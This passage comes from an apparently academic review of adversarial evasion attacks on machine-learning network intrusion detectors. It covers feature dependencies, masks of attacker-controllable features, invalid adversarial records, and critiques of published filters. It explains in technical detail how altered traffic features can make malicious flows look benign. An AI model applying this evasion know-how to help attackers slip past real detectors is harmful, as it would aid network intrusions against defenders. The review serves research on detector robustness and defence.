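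The equation also changes which direction helps the attacker. Suppose a linear model labels a flow malicious if its score s is above 0, and the invented flow scores 0.1. The score falls by 0.02 for each byte added to the mean and rises by 0.003 for each byte added to the total. An attack that raises only the mean, from 100 to 110, lowers the score by 0.2, to −0.1. The model now labels the flow benign, but the record is illegal. Correcting the total to 1,100 raises the score by 0.3, to 0.2, so the flow looks more malicious than it did before the attack.

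With the number of packets fixed, the true effect of changing the mean is

$$\frac{ds}{dm} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial m} + p\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial t} = -0.02 + 10 \times 0.003 = 0.01$$

The attacker should therefore lower the mean. At 80 bytes the total is 800, the score is −0.1, and the record now satisfies the equation. An attack that corrected its results only at the end could miss this solution, because the ordinary gradient points the wrong way from the first step.

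### Minimum, mean and maximum

Many datasets also record the smallest and largest packet sizes in a flow. Chernikova and Oprea list the dependency as minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum. An inequality like this does not usually remove a direction in which the attacker can change the features. If the smallest packet is 40 bytes, the mean is 100 and the largest is 400, the attacker can change all three values slightly without breaking the order.

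The inequality matters most when the values are close together. If every packet has 100 bytes, the minimum, mean and maximum are all 100. Adding independent random noise from the same distribution to each one keeps them in the right order only one time in six, because the six possible orders are equally likely.

Even the right order is not enough. Suppose a flow has 10 packets, the smallest with 40 bytes and the largest with 400. The mean is lowest when the other eight packets also have 40 bytes, which gives (9 × 40 + 400) / 10 = 76. It is highest when they have 400 bytes, which gives 364. A mean of 50 lies between the minimum and the maximum, yet no set of 10 packets can produce it. For n packets with minimum a and maximum b, the full condition is

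$$\frac{(n-1)a + b}{n} \le m \le \frac{a + (n-1)b}{n}$$

With two packets, both sides equal (a + b)/2, so the inequality becomes an equation and removes a direction after all.

Chernikova and Oprea avoid this gap by updating the features as they would change if the attacker added traffic. They compute the mean by dividing the new total by the new number of events. They then replace the minimum if the added value is smaller and the maximum if it is larger. The resulting summary matches a possible set of events if the original did.

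### Rates and families of features

NSL-KDD has no packet count or mean packet size, so the equation from the invented record does not apply to it. Most of its arithmetic constraints involve rates. According to UCI, one feature counts the connections to the same host in the past two seconds, and several others give the percentage of those connections with some property, such as a refused request. If the count is 2, a rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A rate of 0.3 is within the permitted range of 0 to 1, but it would mean 0.6 of a connection. If the count is 13, the possible rates are multiples of 1/13, which the dataset rounds to two decimal places.

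Features may not have the arithmetic relationship their names suggest. Sheatsley and colleagues give the rates of connections to the same service and to different services as an example of features that are derivatives or direct inverses of each other. UCI's descriptions also suggest that the two rates should add up to 1. In many records they do, but one UDP record in the Hugging Face copy has 0.08 and 0.15, and a TCP record has 0.5 and 1, so a checker that required a sum of 1 would reject genuine records. The "different" rate probably counts how many services appear instead of how many connections use them.

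In other data the sum is a real constraint. Chernikova and Oprea attacked a classifier of web domains that used the fractions of connections with empty, HTML, image and other content. Every connection belongs to one of these groups, so the four fractions must add up to 1. In their general example of such a rule, the values 0.2, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.34 are feasible. Changing the first to 0.5 and the last to 0.4 makes them infeasible, because they then add up to 1.36.

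Their framework groups features that must change together into families. At each step, it picks the feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, it first changes one chosen member, such as the number of packets, and then updates the others. If the result exceeds the budget, it halves the change and tries again. The step size comes from the chosen member's own gradient, so the framework may not fully account for effects like the one in the linear-score example.

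A family of dependent features can be large. In their test on traffic from botnets (networks of infected computers), Chernikova and Oprea summarised each machine's connections over one minute, separately for each port. Adding a single TCP connection raises at least four features for its port: the total bytes, packets and duration, and the number of TCP connections. It also changes a minimum or maximum whenever the new connection falls outside the existing range. An l0 budget would count this one decision by the attacker as four or more changes.

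One of Chernikova and Oprea's adversarial examples includes a connection with 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each, and its total of 112,404 bytes is exactly the product of the two. The packet size is below the 1,500-byte limit they impose. The connection lasts 432 seconds, which leaves about five seconds between packets if the attacker spaces them evenly. That is short enough to keep Zeek from closing the connection as idle, which they say it does after a pause of, for instance, 30 seconds. The log has no return packets, which is odd because opening a TCP connection normally requires a reply, but a record they print from the original traffic also has none.

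### How later studies treat numerical dependencies

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, criticise Sheatsley and colleagues for paying less attention to numerical dependencies than to categorical ones. They name duration, packet sizes and byte counts as features with important continuous relationships. The criticism is fair, because a rule that gives each feature its own permitted set cannot express an equation between several numbers. This limitation probably matters less for NSL-KDD than for a dataset with packet counts, byte totals and mean sizes, where the same rules would accept byte totals that are inconsistent with the other two values.

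However, Grini and colleagues' published filter does not check equations either. For a TCP record, it checks that the UDP and ICMP indicators are 0, that the binary features are 0 or 1, and that TCP permits the record's service and status. Their section on numerical dependencies deals mainly with one-hot encoding and the rounding of binary features, which are value-type constraints. They leave continuous features free to change. If the invented record had a mean size of 110 bytes and a total of 1,000, the filter would not remove it. The filter can therefore miss illegal records, so the share it rejects may be lower than the share that is illegal.

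Studies in the wider literature also differ in how much attention they give to dependencies. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* sorts constraints into limits on which features can change, rules about each feature's type and range, and relations between features. It counts 13 studies that address all three, five that address only types and ranges, and five that address only relations. The review also warns that explicit rules guarantee valid records only if they are correct and complete. Missing rules allow invalid records, and badly specified ones can exclude records that an attacker could produce.

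Researchers sometimes recognise a dependency without enforcing it. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, point out that some features in NetFlow, a common format for flow records, are deterministic functions of others, so an unconstrained perturbation can produce a record that no real flow could generate. Yet they define their attacks by an l-infinity budget of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature and include no equations between features. For UNSW-NB15 they also store the protocol as a single integer, so the budget applies to it as if it were a quantity. The accuracy losses they report probably come partly from records that could not exist, and their robustness scores do not separate these from valid ones.

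## Features the attacker cannot control

The unconstrained attack on the invented flow record also lowered the round-trip time from 20 to 14 milliseconds. That value is valid, but an attacker whose packets need 20 milliseconds to reach the server and return cannot achieve it.

### Round-trip times, replies and other people's traffic

A round-trip time depends on the route between two machines and on how quickly the other machine answers. If the measurement includes a packet that the attacker has to send, the attacker can lengthen the time by waiting before sending it. To shorten the time, the attacker would have to work from a machine closer to the server.

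The attacker has only indirect control over the server's replies. The server's software determines how many bytes it returns, which flags it sets and how much data it accepts at once. The attacker can influence the size of a reply by choosing what to request, since requesting a large file brings a larger reply than requesting a missing page. However, the attacker cannot get a reply of exactly 1,340 bytes unless the server has something of that size.

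Other features depend on traffic from machines the attacker does not control. In NSL-KDD, 19 of the 41 features summarise several connections, nine of them over a two-second window and ten over the recent history of a host. Suppose that within two seconds, other users open 30 successful connections to a server and an attacker attempts 20 that the server refuses. The connection count is 50 and the refusal rate is 0.4. The attacker can halve the rate by opening 50 more connections that succeed, but this doubles the count to 100. Making fewer attempts lowers both numbers but slows the attack, and the count cannot fall below the 30 connections from other users.

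### Three degrees of control

In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) sorts features by who controls them, following earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues.

- Directly controllable features describe what the attacker's own machine sends, such as its packet and byte counts, durations and totals of flags.
- Indirectly controllable features are aggregate statistics that the attacker can influence by repeating some behaviour across many flows. The connection count and refusal rate above belong here.
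- Uncontrollable features depend on the remote machine or on the network between the two.

The size of a server's reply is hard to place in this scheme because the remote machine determines it, but the attacker can influence it within a single flow by requesting something else. Li's simulated attacker perturbs only the directly controllable features and changes the other two groups only where a value has to be recalculated. A real attacker who can open hundreds of connections has more options.

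### Masks

Attack software enforces such a division with a mask, a list that has a 1 for each feature the attacker may change and a 0 for each feature that must stay the same. If m_j is the mask entry for feature j, δ_j the change to that feature and ε the l-infinity budget, the rule is

$$|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon\, m_j$$

A feature with m_j = 1 can move by up to ε in either direction, and a feature with m_j = 0 has a budget of zero. FGSM needs only one extra multiplication to follow this rule:

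$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, m \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. PGD applies the same mask at every step, and to its random starting point if it uses one. JSMA can remove the frozen features from its list of candidates. With one-hot encoding, the mask has to freeze all the indicators of a category or none of them, because freezing the TCP indicator while UDP remains free would allow a flow with two protocols.

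### The effect on a linear model

For a linear model, it is easy to calculate how much a mask costs the attacker. The score is the sum of each feature times its weight w_j, plus a constant, so a change of δ_j moves the score by w_j δ_j. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves each available feature by the full budget, downwards if its weight is positive and upwards if it is negative. Each of these moves lowers the score by ε|w_j|. They do not interfere with one another, so the largest possible reduction is

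$$\varepsilon \sum_j m_j\,|w_j|$$

In words, this is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights over the controllable features.

Suppose a model uses three features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and labels a flow malicious if its score is above 0. A malicious flow has a score of 0.5, and the attacker's perturbation budget is 0.1. The mask keeps the round-trip time fixed.

| Feature | Weight | Best change | Effect without mask | Effect with mask |
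|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Duration | −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Round-trip time | 4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Final score | | | −0.2 | 0.2 |

With the mask, the model still detects the flow, which would otherwise pass as benign. To evade detection, the attacker would need a budget of about 0.17 instead of 0.07.

If the mask had frozen the duration instead, the attacker could still have lowered the score by 0.6, which is enough. So the attack's success depends on how much weight the frozen features have, and their number is a poor guide to this.

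### Frozen features that change anyway

The formula assumes that a frozen feature's value does not change. This assumption fails if the feature is computed from others that the attacker controls.

Suppose the model also gives a weight of 3 to the total bytes in both directions, on the same scale as the bytes sent. The mask freezes this total because it includes the server's replies. But if the attacker sends less and the replies stay the same, the total must fall. Lowering the bytes sent by 0.1 then lowers the score by a further 0.3, so the full reduction is 0.6 and the model classifies the flow as benign. If the total had a negative weight, its fall would raise the score and make evasion harder.

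Li calls such features descendants of the controllable ones. One example is a rate computed by dividing a count by a duration. Li's software changes the controllable features within the budget, then recalculates everything that depends on them, so a descendant can move further than the budget allows. To find the descendants in a dataset without a published list of formulas, Li takes some sample records, randomly perturbs the controllable features of each record eight times, and notes which other features change. This method can miss a link that appears only in unusual records.

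Li used RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, to test how much descendants matter. The detectors were language models that read each flow's features as text. The attack tried 20 random changes to the controllable features and kept the most damaging one.

| Features given to the detector | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All the usual ones | 99.4–99.6 | 5–12 |
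| Without directly controllable features | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| Without their descendants either | 85.7–92.2 | Unchanged |

In this test, removing the directly controllable features prevented nearly all of the damage. Removing their descendants as well left the attacker with no influence over the detector's input, but lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 points.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot change the features that the mask treats as fixed, though. The last detector still used the duration of the flow, which an attacker can surely lengthen by pausing between packets. It also used the number of packets the server sent back, which usually rises when the server receives more packets.

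*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) measured how often a mask leaves a record inconsistent. It checked eight equations, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration, on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, another intrusion-detection dataset. Every unaltered test flow satisfied all eight. After masked attacks, the share of altered flows that broke an equation, averaged over the eight equations, was at least 74% even at the smallest budget and at most 93%.

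Zaro then ran most of the attacks again, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The results hardly changed. In the strongest test, a convolutional neural network detected 20.7% of the altered attacks with the recalculation and 18.7% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. So these attacks had gained little from the inconsistent records.

Zaro's list of frozen features includes the ratio of downloaded to uploaded traffic, although the attacker may change the number of packets sent. If the ratio counts packets and each side sends 10, it is 1. If the attacker sends 20 and the server still sends 10, the ratio must fall to 0.5. Keeping it at 1 produces a flow that could not have happened, rather than modelling a weaker attacker.

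### Features that carry the attack

An attacker can control some features but has to keep them roughly the same for the attack to work. A flood has to send a lot of traffic, and a scan that contacts only one port reveals very little. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore require a perturbed flow to keep its attack behaviour, so a denial-of-service attack must remain a denial-of-service attack.

This is hard to check from a record. Traffic that would overwhelm a family business's network might have little effect on a government's. Replaying the NSL-KDD attacks on modern machines would not answer the question either, because the hardware and software have changed too much. For probing attacks, it is unclear even how to measure success, since the value of the information depends on what the attacker wanted.

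Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, use a substitute that needs no replay. For each class of traffic, they record the smallest and largest value of every continuous feature and the set of observed values for every categorical one. An altered flow has to stay within these limits for its original class, both during the attack's search and when a later step corrects rule violations. They argue that this restricts the altered flow to behaviour already observed in the class. In their example from NSL-KDD, the packet rates of flooding attacks run from about 0.75 to 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who wants a flood to look benign has to aim for the part of that range where benign flows also occur.

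These limits are easy to compute, but they treat each feature separately. Suppose one recorded flood sent 1,000 packets a second for a minute and another sent 100,000 packets in a single second. A flow of 1,000 packets a second for one second is within the recorded ranges for both rate and duration, but it has only 1,000 packets and may not overload anything. The limits also depend on which attacks the dataset contains. A single odd record can widen a range, and an effective attack that nobody recorded may fall outside it.

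Restricting a feature to its class range also doesn't replace a mask, because the feature can still change within that range even if the attacker cannot control it. If the round-trip times of recorded floods run from 5 to 300 milliseconds, a change from 200 to 10 milliseconds would be allowed.

### Prices instead of prohibitions

A mask marks each feature as changeable or not, but many changes are possible yet difficult. For example, an attacker could shorten the round-trip time by renting a machine near the target, but this takes money and effort. In *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith (2020) include the difficulty of changing each feature in the function that the attack optimises. They also define a measure of attack cost and use it in assessing a model's robustness. Their attacks still succeeded against deep-learning detectors on two benchmark datasets.

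The simplest version of this idea gives each feature a price c_j per unit of change and has the attacker minimise the total:

$$\sum_j c_j\,|\delta_j|$$

In the three-feature example, suppose the penalty per unit of change is 1 for the bytes sent and the duration, and 10 for the round-trip time. The attacker has to lower the score by slightly more than 0.5. This takes either a change of about 0.125 in the round-trip time, with a penalty of 1.25, or a change of about 0.25 in the bytes sent, with a penalty of only 0.25. The attacker should therefore leave the round-trip time alone, even though it has the largest weight. Raising its penalty without limit would have the same effect as a mask. Penalties can also differ by direction, so that lengthening a round-trip time has a small penalty and shortening it has a large one.

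The drawback is that someone has to choose a number for how hard each feature is to change. Experts may agree that a round-trip time is harder to change than a byte count, but they have no obvious way to decide whether it is 10 or 1,000 times harder. The attack difficulty that such a study reports depends on this choice.

### Freezing features at random

In their 2020 experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues froze features at random and measured how many the attacker could do without. They were trying to avoid arguing over individual features. Their attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, but a critic might say that they worked only because they changed features that the attack needs or that the attacker cannot control.

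They trained a new model on the full NSL-KDD training set. From the test set, they took the 100 flows in each attack family that the model classified correctly with the most confidence. The remote-to-local family had only 17 correctly classified flows, so the total was 317 flows instead of 400. They then froze sets of features, ranging in size from 1 to all 41, and ran their modified JSMA on each of the 317 flows with each set. Where a size had more than 1,500 possible sets, they drew 1,500 at random. This gave 55,723 sets and 17,664,191 attempts.

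The success rate began to fall noticeably when the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and it was slightly below 50% with five. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that stricter constraints would make little difference to the attacker's success. The choice of flows supports this conclusion, because confidently classified flows should be harder than average to disguise.

However, the result is an average over random sets, and a real attacker's set of controllable features is not random. A hypothetical model might depend on only five of the 41 features and be fooled by an attacker who controls any one of them. A random set of five controllable features would include at least one of those five 49.7% of the time, which is close to what the experiment found at five features. A random set of 12 would do so 84% of the time. Yet an attacker who could not control any of those five features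 would never succeed, even with control of the other 36.

The real model was probably not that simple. In the main experiments, the attack usually changed the service or the count of operations on access control files. Only 23% of random five-feature sets include either one, so the attack must often have succeeded by changing other features. But the average success rate doesn't reveal whether most sets worked about half the time, or half of them nearly always worked and the rest almost never did.

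Random sets are also unlikely to exclude all the features that an attacker would be unable to control together. Someone who cannot influence NSL-KDD's 19 summary features still controls 22 others, and the experiment found little loss when the attacker controlled that many. But a random set of 22 includes about ten of the summary features on average, and even among random sets of five, only 3.5% contain none. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about this attacker. Running the attack once with those 19 features frozen would have been more informative than testing thousands of random sets.

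The attack may also have changed features that were meant to be frozen. Sheatsley and colleagues removed the frozen features from the list that the attack searches, but their algorithm for resolving conflicts does not check that list when it switches the protocol or sets forbidden features to 0. As published, the algorithm could therefore change a frozen protocol because the attack had selected a new service. If the software worked the same way, some successes relied on changes to features that the attacker was not supposed to control.

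### Three lists from 2026

More recent studies choose the frozen features deliberately, but they do not choose the same ones.

Zaro lets the attacker change 42 of 82 features. It assumes that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim replies or how the networking software manages the exchange. It therefore fixes all features of the victim's replies, as well as the protocol, the initial window sizes and all counts of TCP flags. The 42 changeable features include some aggregates over both directions, such as the mean packet length, which Zaro acknowledges depend partly on the victim.

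Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, allow changes to 23 of 29 NetFlow features. The other six are categorical and stay fixed. They include the protocol, the DNS query type and the FTP server's return code. The rule depends on whether a feature is categorical, not on who controls it, so it freezes the query type, which the sender chooses, but allows changes to the bytes and packets that the server sends back.

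Li uses a separate mask for each of three datasets and counts totals of the flags sent by the attacker's machine as directly controllable.

| Study | Changeable features | TCP flags | Server's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaro | 42 of 82 | Frozen | Frozen, except within two-way aggregates |
| Atif and Ali | 23 of 29 | Not frozen | Not frozen |
| Li | Varies by dataset | Sender's flags changeable | Frozen unless computed from changeable features |

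The studies disagree about flags because they assume different kinds of attacker. Zaro assumes that the operating system sets the flags, as it does for an ordinary program. An attacker who builds packets by hand can set any flag, although a wrong one may end the connection. Keeping the flag counts completely fixed is hard to justify in either case, because nearly every packet in an open TCP connection carries an ACK flag, which confirms that earlier data arrived. Zaro allows extra packets, and ten of them would add about ten to the ACK count.

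The choice of list could matter a great deal. Zaro's two tree-based models, a random forest and XGBoost, still detected more than 99% of altered attacks at a budget that roughly doubles a typical feature. An exact search confirmed that almost none of the tested flows could be changed within the limits to evade detection. Zaro suggests, but did not test, that the trees rely heavily on reply and flag features that the mask freezes. In the linear model, this would correspond to large weights on frozen features. The exact search covers only changes that the mask permits, so it does not rule out evasion by an attacker who can also set flags.

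Atif and Ali also attacked an XGBoost model, by moving each malicious flow part of the way towards the average benign flow. Moving the flows a fifth of the way lowered the model's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.997 to 0.619. The two studies used different data, features and budgets, so the mask is only one possible reason for the gap. Attacking one model under both kinds of mask would show how much of the gap is due to the mask.

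## The view that constraints protect models

Value types, dependencies and uncontrollable features each rule out some of the changes an attacker could make. If they rule out most of the changes that fool a model, the model is safer than ordinary attacks suggest. Sheatsley and colleagues argued in 2021 that adversarial examples that break the rules of their domain pose no risk, because any vigilant system could discard them. They also concluded that constrained domains are naturally more robust than images.

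Discarding an attack's illegal outputs is not enough to show that a model is robust. If most of the outputs are illegal, most of them are harmless. But the attack may never have searched for legal adversarial examples, so they may still be common.

### Many features, many rules

An l-infinity budget limits how much each feature can change but not how many features can change. FGSM and PGD therefore change nearly all of them, and each change can break a rule. Suppose an attack's changes affect 20 rules and break each one with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. Then 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the records obey all 20 rules, and the other 64% are illegal. If the changes affect only two rules, about 10% are illegal.

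Real rules are not independent, and FGSM breaks some of them almost every time. Merzouk and three colleagues reported a large proportion of invalid examples in *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* (2020). Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, includes the group's larger follow-up from 2022, which compares seven attacks:

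- FGSM and JSMA;
- the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does;
- DeepFool, which looks for the shortest way across the model's decision boundary;
- three attacks by Carlini and Wagner, each of which minimises a different norm.

The group trained a small neural network on each of three datasets: NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CIDDS-001, which comes from a simulated network in 2017. The attacks altered only the malicious test records. The group then checked every altered record for three faults: a value outside the range found in the test data, a binary feature that was neither 0 nor 1, and a categorical feature with more than one active category.

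A single fault makes a record invalid, so the invalid rate, the share of an attack's outputs that are invalid, is at least as high as the largest of the three failure rates. The table gives this minimum for each dataset.

| Attack | Inputs changed on NSL-KDD (average) | Invalid on NSL-KDD, at least (%) | Invalid on UNSW-NB15, at least (%) | Invalid on CIDDS-001, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
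| FGSM | 120.99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BIM | 120.94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepFool | 120.99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Carlini–Wagner l2 | 13.85 | 100 | 99.97 | 99.92 |
| Carlini–Wagner l-infinity | 16.96 | 75.46 | 93.38 | 99.82 |
| Carlini–Wagner l0 | 3.74 | 70.27 | 32.77 | 99.74 |
| JSMA | 2.32 | 31.93 | 68.32 | 0.67 |

Some of the altered records are impossible. DeepFool produced a connection that received −200 megabytes, and FGSM produced one that lasted −22 seconds. The l0 attack set a packet's "time to live" to 474, but that eight-bit field cannot exceed 255.

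The range check is stricter than necessary. The group switched off clipping to compare the attacks at full strength, and clipping would have turned the −22 seconds into 0. The check also rejects any value beyond the most extreme one in the test data, even if the network allows it. Even with clipping, however, FGSM would produce invalid records, because it moves every indicator by 0.1. A 0 can become 0.1 and a 1 can become 0.9, and clipping leaves both values as they are. A record would pass only if FGSM happened to lower every 0 and raise every 1, because clipping would then undo these changes.

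Before the attacks, the study's models detected 74.20% of the malicious records in NSL-KDD, 88.01% in UNSW-NB15 and 99.52% in CIDDS-001. After FGSM, BIM or JSMA, they detected about 25.8%, 11.99% and 0.47%. Merzouk knew of no clear reason why such different attacks had the same effect. But each dataset's before and after rates add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the attacks probably reversed every prediction, including those for malicious records that the model had already missed. An attacker would leave those records alone. On NSL-KDD, FGSM therefore seems to have fooled the model on every malicious record it could detect, but only by using records that could not exist.

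The JSMA result on CIDDS-001 fits poorly with the view that constraints protect models. Fewer than 1% of JSMA's outputs failed any one check, yet the model's detection rate fell from 99.52% to 0.47%. At least 98% of the altered records passed all three checks and evaded detection. These records may still be invalid, because the checks did not cover dependencies between features. JSMA changed about two inputs per record, and a changed byte count, for example, may no longer match the packet count. Merzouk describes the criteria as necessary but not sufficient for a valid record.

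### Illegal records with whole categories

In their 2021 experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues used a version of PGD that changed continuous features by 0.01 at each iteration but changed categories in whole steps, so no output could be illegal because of a fractional category such as "half TCP". They then counted the illegal outputs by testing them against rules that a program had learned from the data. Most of these rules link several features.

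They cut the NSL-KDD dataset from 41 features to 11 so that the program could learn the rules in a reasonable time, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. Their other dataset describes 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing pages, by ten features. After more than ten iterations, at least 60% of PGD's outputs were illegal on both datasets, and the highest rate was 82%. Fractional categories account for many of the failures in Merzouk's results, but they cannot explain these rates.

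Sheatsley and colleagues then tried to repair the illegal outputs. For each feature, they counted how many rules its current value satisfied. They kept most features fixed and let a solver search for values of the 20% with the lowest counts (two features in either dataset) that would satisfy every rule. On the phishing data, this step restored up to 34 percentage points of the model's accuracy, although that figure counts examples the solver could not repair as correctly classified.

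Part of the gain came from examples that the solver did repair. When PGD had run for only a few iterations, the solver could fix most of its outputs, but the model then classified many of them correctly because the repair had undone the attack, much as rounding did in the TCP example.

Sheatsley and colleagues also tried enforcing the rules at every iteration. In some cases, the legal records around an input formed what they called "archipelagos", small islands with illegal records between them. An attack that moves in small steps gets stuck on the island where it starts. They inferred that the practical threat is smaller than ordinary attacks suggest, sometimes much smaller. That seems right for attacks that move in small steps, but an attacker who can switch protocol or service may be able to jump to another island.

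Their own alternative to PGD changes the single most influential feature at each iteration, as JSMA does. After ten iterations, at most 10% of its outputs were illegal, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. On the phishing data, the solver failed on about 40% of PGD's outputs. The share of illegal outputs therefore depends partly on the choice of attack.

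### Seven attacks and a filter

Grini and colleagues reported the largest reductions in the danger posed by attacks. They trained a neural network on NSL-KDD and attacked it with FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, JSMA, a Carlini–Wagner attack and ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. They altered only malicious records, then passed them through a filter meant to keep only valid ones. Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, and the "severity" of most attacks fell by 52.49% to 99.84%.

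The paper does not define severity, but it appears to be the share of malicious records that fool the classifier. It is also unclear whether the reductions are relative or in percentage points. Elsewhere, the paper reports a fall from 53.80% to 1.70% as a reduction of 52.10%, which is a difference in percentage points. If severity was close to 100% before filtering, the two readings give nearly the same result.

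Grini and colleagues also tested whether examples made against their network would fool other classifiers. The table shows the severity of three attacks on five of the seven classifiers, before and after filtering.

| Classifier | PGD before (%) | PGD after (%) | JSMA before (%) | JSMA after (%) | Carlini–Wagner before (%) | Carlini–Wagner after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.80 | 1.70 | 36.32 | 25.55 | 35.84 | 25.55 |
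| Decision tree | 37.96 | 2.35 | 36.99 | 23.29 | 32.83 | 23.29 |
| Random forest | 48.03 | 4.27 | 41.61 | 4.27 | 39.20 | 31.39 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 38.42 | 0.85 | 35.39 | 44.13 | 35.29 | 25.75 |
| Convolutional neural network | 54.38 | 0.16 | 23.83 | 9.98 | 8.53 | 1.92 |

PGD lost nearly all its effect on every classifier, while JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack kept much more of theirs on several of the older types of model. Some of the remaining effect may be errors the classifiers would make without an attack. After filtering, both JSMA and Carlini–Wagner had a severity of 25.55% on the support vector machine and 23.29% on the decision tree, and two different attacks would be unlikely to give identical results if their perturbations caused the errors. For comparison, Merzouk's network missed about 26% of the malicious NSL-KDD records without any attack.

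JSMA's severity on k-nearest neighbours rose from 35.39% to 44.13%. A filter that only removes records cannot raise this share if the total stays the same, so either Grini and colleagues divided by the number of surviving records, or the filter must have changed some records and removed others. They conclude that restricting examples to valid values "often amplifies" their impact, but severity rose in only this one of their 42 comparisons.

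### The filter as published

The invalid rates depend on the filter. The published version converts the binary features and the three protocol indicators to integers before it checks a record. It then keeps a TCP record only if these values pass its checks and at least one service and at least one status that TCP permits are equal to 1.

As printed, the filter keeps only TCP records. It takes lists of UDP and ICMP services as inputs but never uses them. Its title limits it to the "TCP case", so Grini and colleagues may have run similar filters for the other two protocols. If they ran only this one on all the records, it would have rejected every UDP and ICMP record, including unaltered ones. If UDP and ICMP records made up 20% of the total, for example, an attack that changed nothing would have an invalid rate of 20%, and a reported rate of 80.3% would correspond to a rate of 75.4% among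 the TCP records.

The conversion to integers could have a much larger effect. The paper's text describes rounding to the nearest integer, but the algorithm "casts" the values. In Python, the usual language for such experiments, a cast normally drops the fraction. A value of 1.1 becomes 1 either way, but 0.9 becomes 1 if rounded and 0 if truncated.

Suppose FGSM changes the TCP indicator of a TCP record by 0.1. The record passes the protocol check if the indicator rises to 1.1, but if it falls to 0.9, it is truncated to 0, and the filter rejects the record for having no protocol. Whether the record counts as valid would therefore depend on the sign of one gradient.

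The service and the status raise the same problem if the software truncates them too. If FGSM were equally likely to raise or lower each of the three active indicators, only one record in eight would keep all three, so the invalid rate would be 87.5%. If the software rounded instead, every indicator would return to its original value at any budget below 0.5, and every TCP record would pass. The software may also leave the service and status unconverted, since the algorithm does not clearly include them in the conversion. In that case, values such as 0.9 and 1.1 would fail the test that requires them to equal 1, and the filter would reject nearly everything that FGSM produced.

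Grini and colleagues do not state their budgets, so it is hard to say which of these happened. But a high invalid rate for FGSM, BIM or PGD is hard to explain by rounding unless the budget was at least 0.5 or the filter removed many UDP and ICMP records. Truncation could also explain why none of the PGD, FGSM, BIM or DeepFool examples created with a convolutional network was valid. Grini and colleagues took this result as a sign that complex models are more robust. If the software truncated, it could instead mean that the attacks lowered an active indicator in every record.

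The filter is also too lenient in places, because it accepts a record with two active TCP services and does not check numerical equations. The 80.3% figure could therefore be too high or too low. The broader finding that FGSM produces illegal records does not depend on this filter, because Merzouk's separate checks also support it.

### Discarding illegal records as a defence

A detector that computes its own features from packets should rarely see an illegal record, because no traffic can produce one. A rule that discards illegal records therefore adds protection mainly where an attacker could tamper with the records directly, for example if one machine computes them and sends them to another for classification.

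Discarding records that break the rules can also remove genuine ones if the rules come from data. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training records alone, the rules rejected 401 genuine NSL-KDD test records, or 1.7%, and 0.45% of the genuine phishing test records. At a rate of 1.7%, a network with a million flows a day would have 17,000 false rejections daily.

Some of the learned rules describe real properties of the network data. For example, a connection that the other machine refused must have sent 0 bytes, because NSL-KDD counts bytes only after the connection has opened. Other rules only describe attacks in the dataset. One requires flows with certain connection errors to be spread across several destinations, a pattern that Sheatsley and colleagues traced almost entirely to probing attacks. A new attack could break that rule with traffic that is still possible.

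If the system ignores a rejected record but lets the traffic through, an attacker can hide by sending unusual traffic that breaks a learned rule. Operators could avoid this problem by using violations to pick out flows that deserve attention, as Sheatsley and colleagues suggest. They also suggest treating a rising violation rate as a sign that normal traffic has changed and that the rules need updating.

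Merzouk tested a defence that tries to clean records instead of discarding them. It adds noise to each record, then reconstructs the record with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise. The reconstruction should resemble the original training data, without the attacker's perturbation. The best amount of noise depended on the size of the perturbation, which a defender would not normally know.

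### Unconstrained tests as an upper bound

Supporters of unconstrained attacks can accept all these rates of invalid examples and still argue that unconstrained tests are useful. An unconstrained attacker can do everything a constrained one can, and more. A model that withstands the unconstrained attacker must therefore also withstand the constrained one, so an unconstrained test can only overstate the danger, which these supporters consider safer than understating it.

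If B is the set of perturbations within the budget and Ω is the set of perturbations that lead to legal records, the argument is

$$\max_{\delta \in B \cap \Omega} L(x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in B} L(x+\delta, y)$$

The left side is the largest loss that a legal perturbation within the budget can cause. It cannot exceed the right side, because every perturbation allowed on the left is also allowed on the right.

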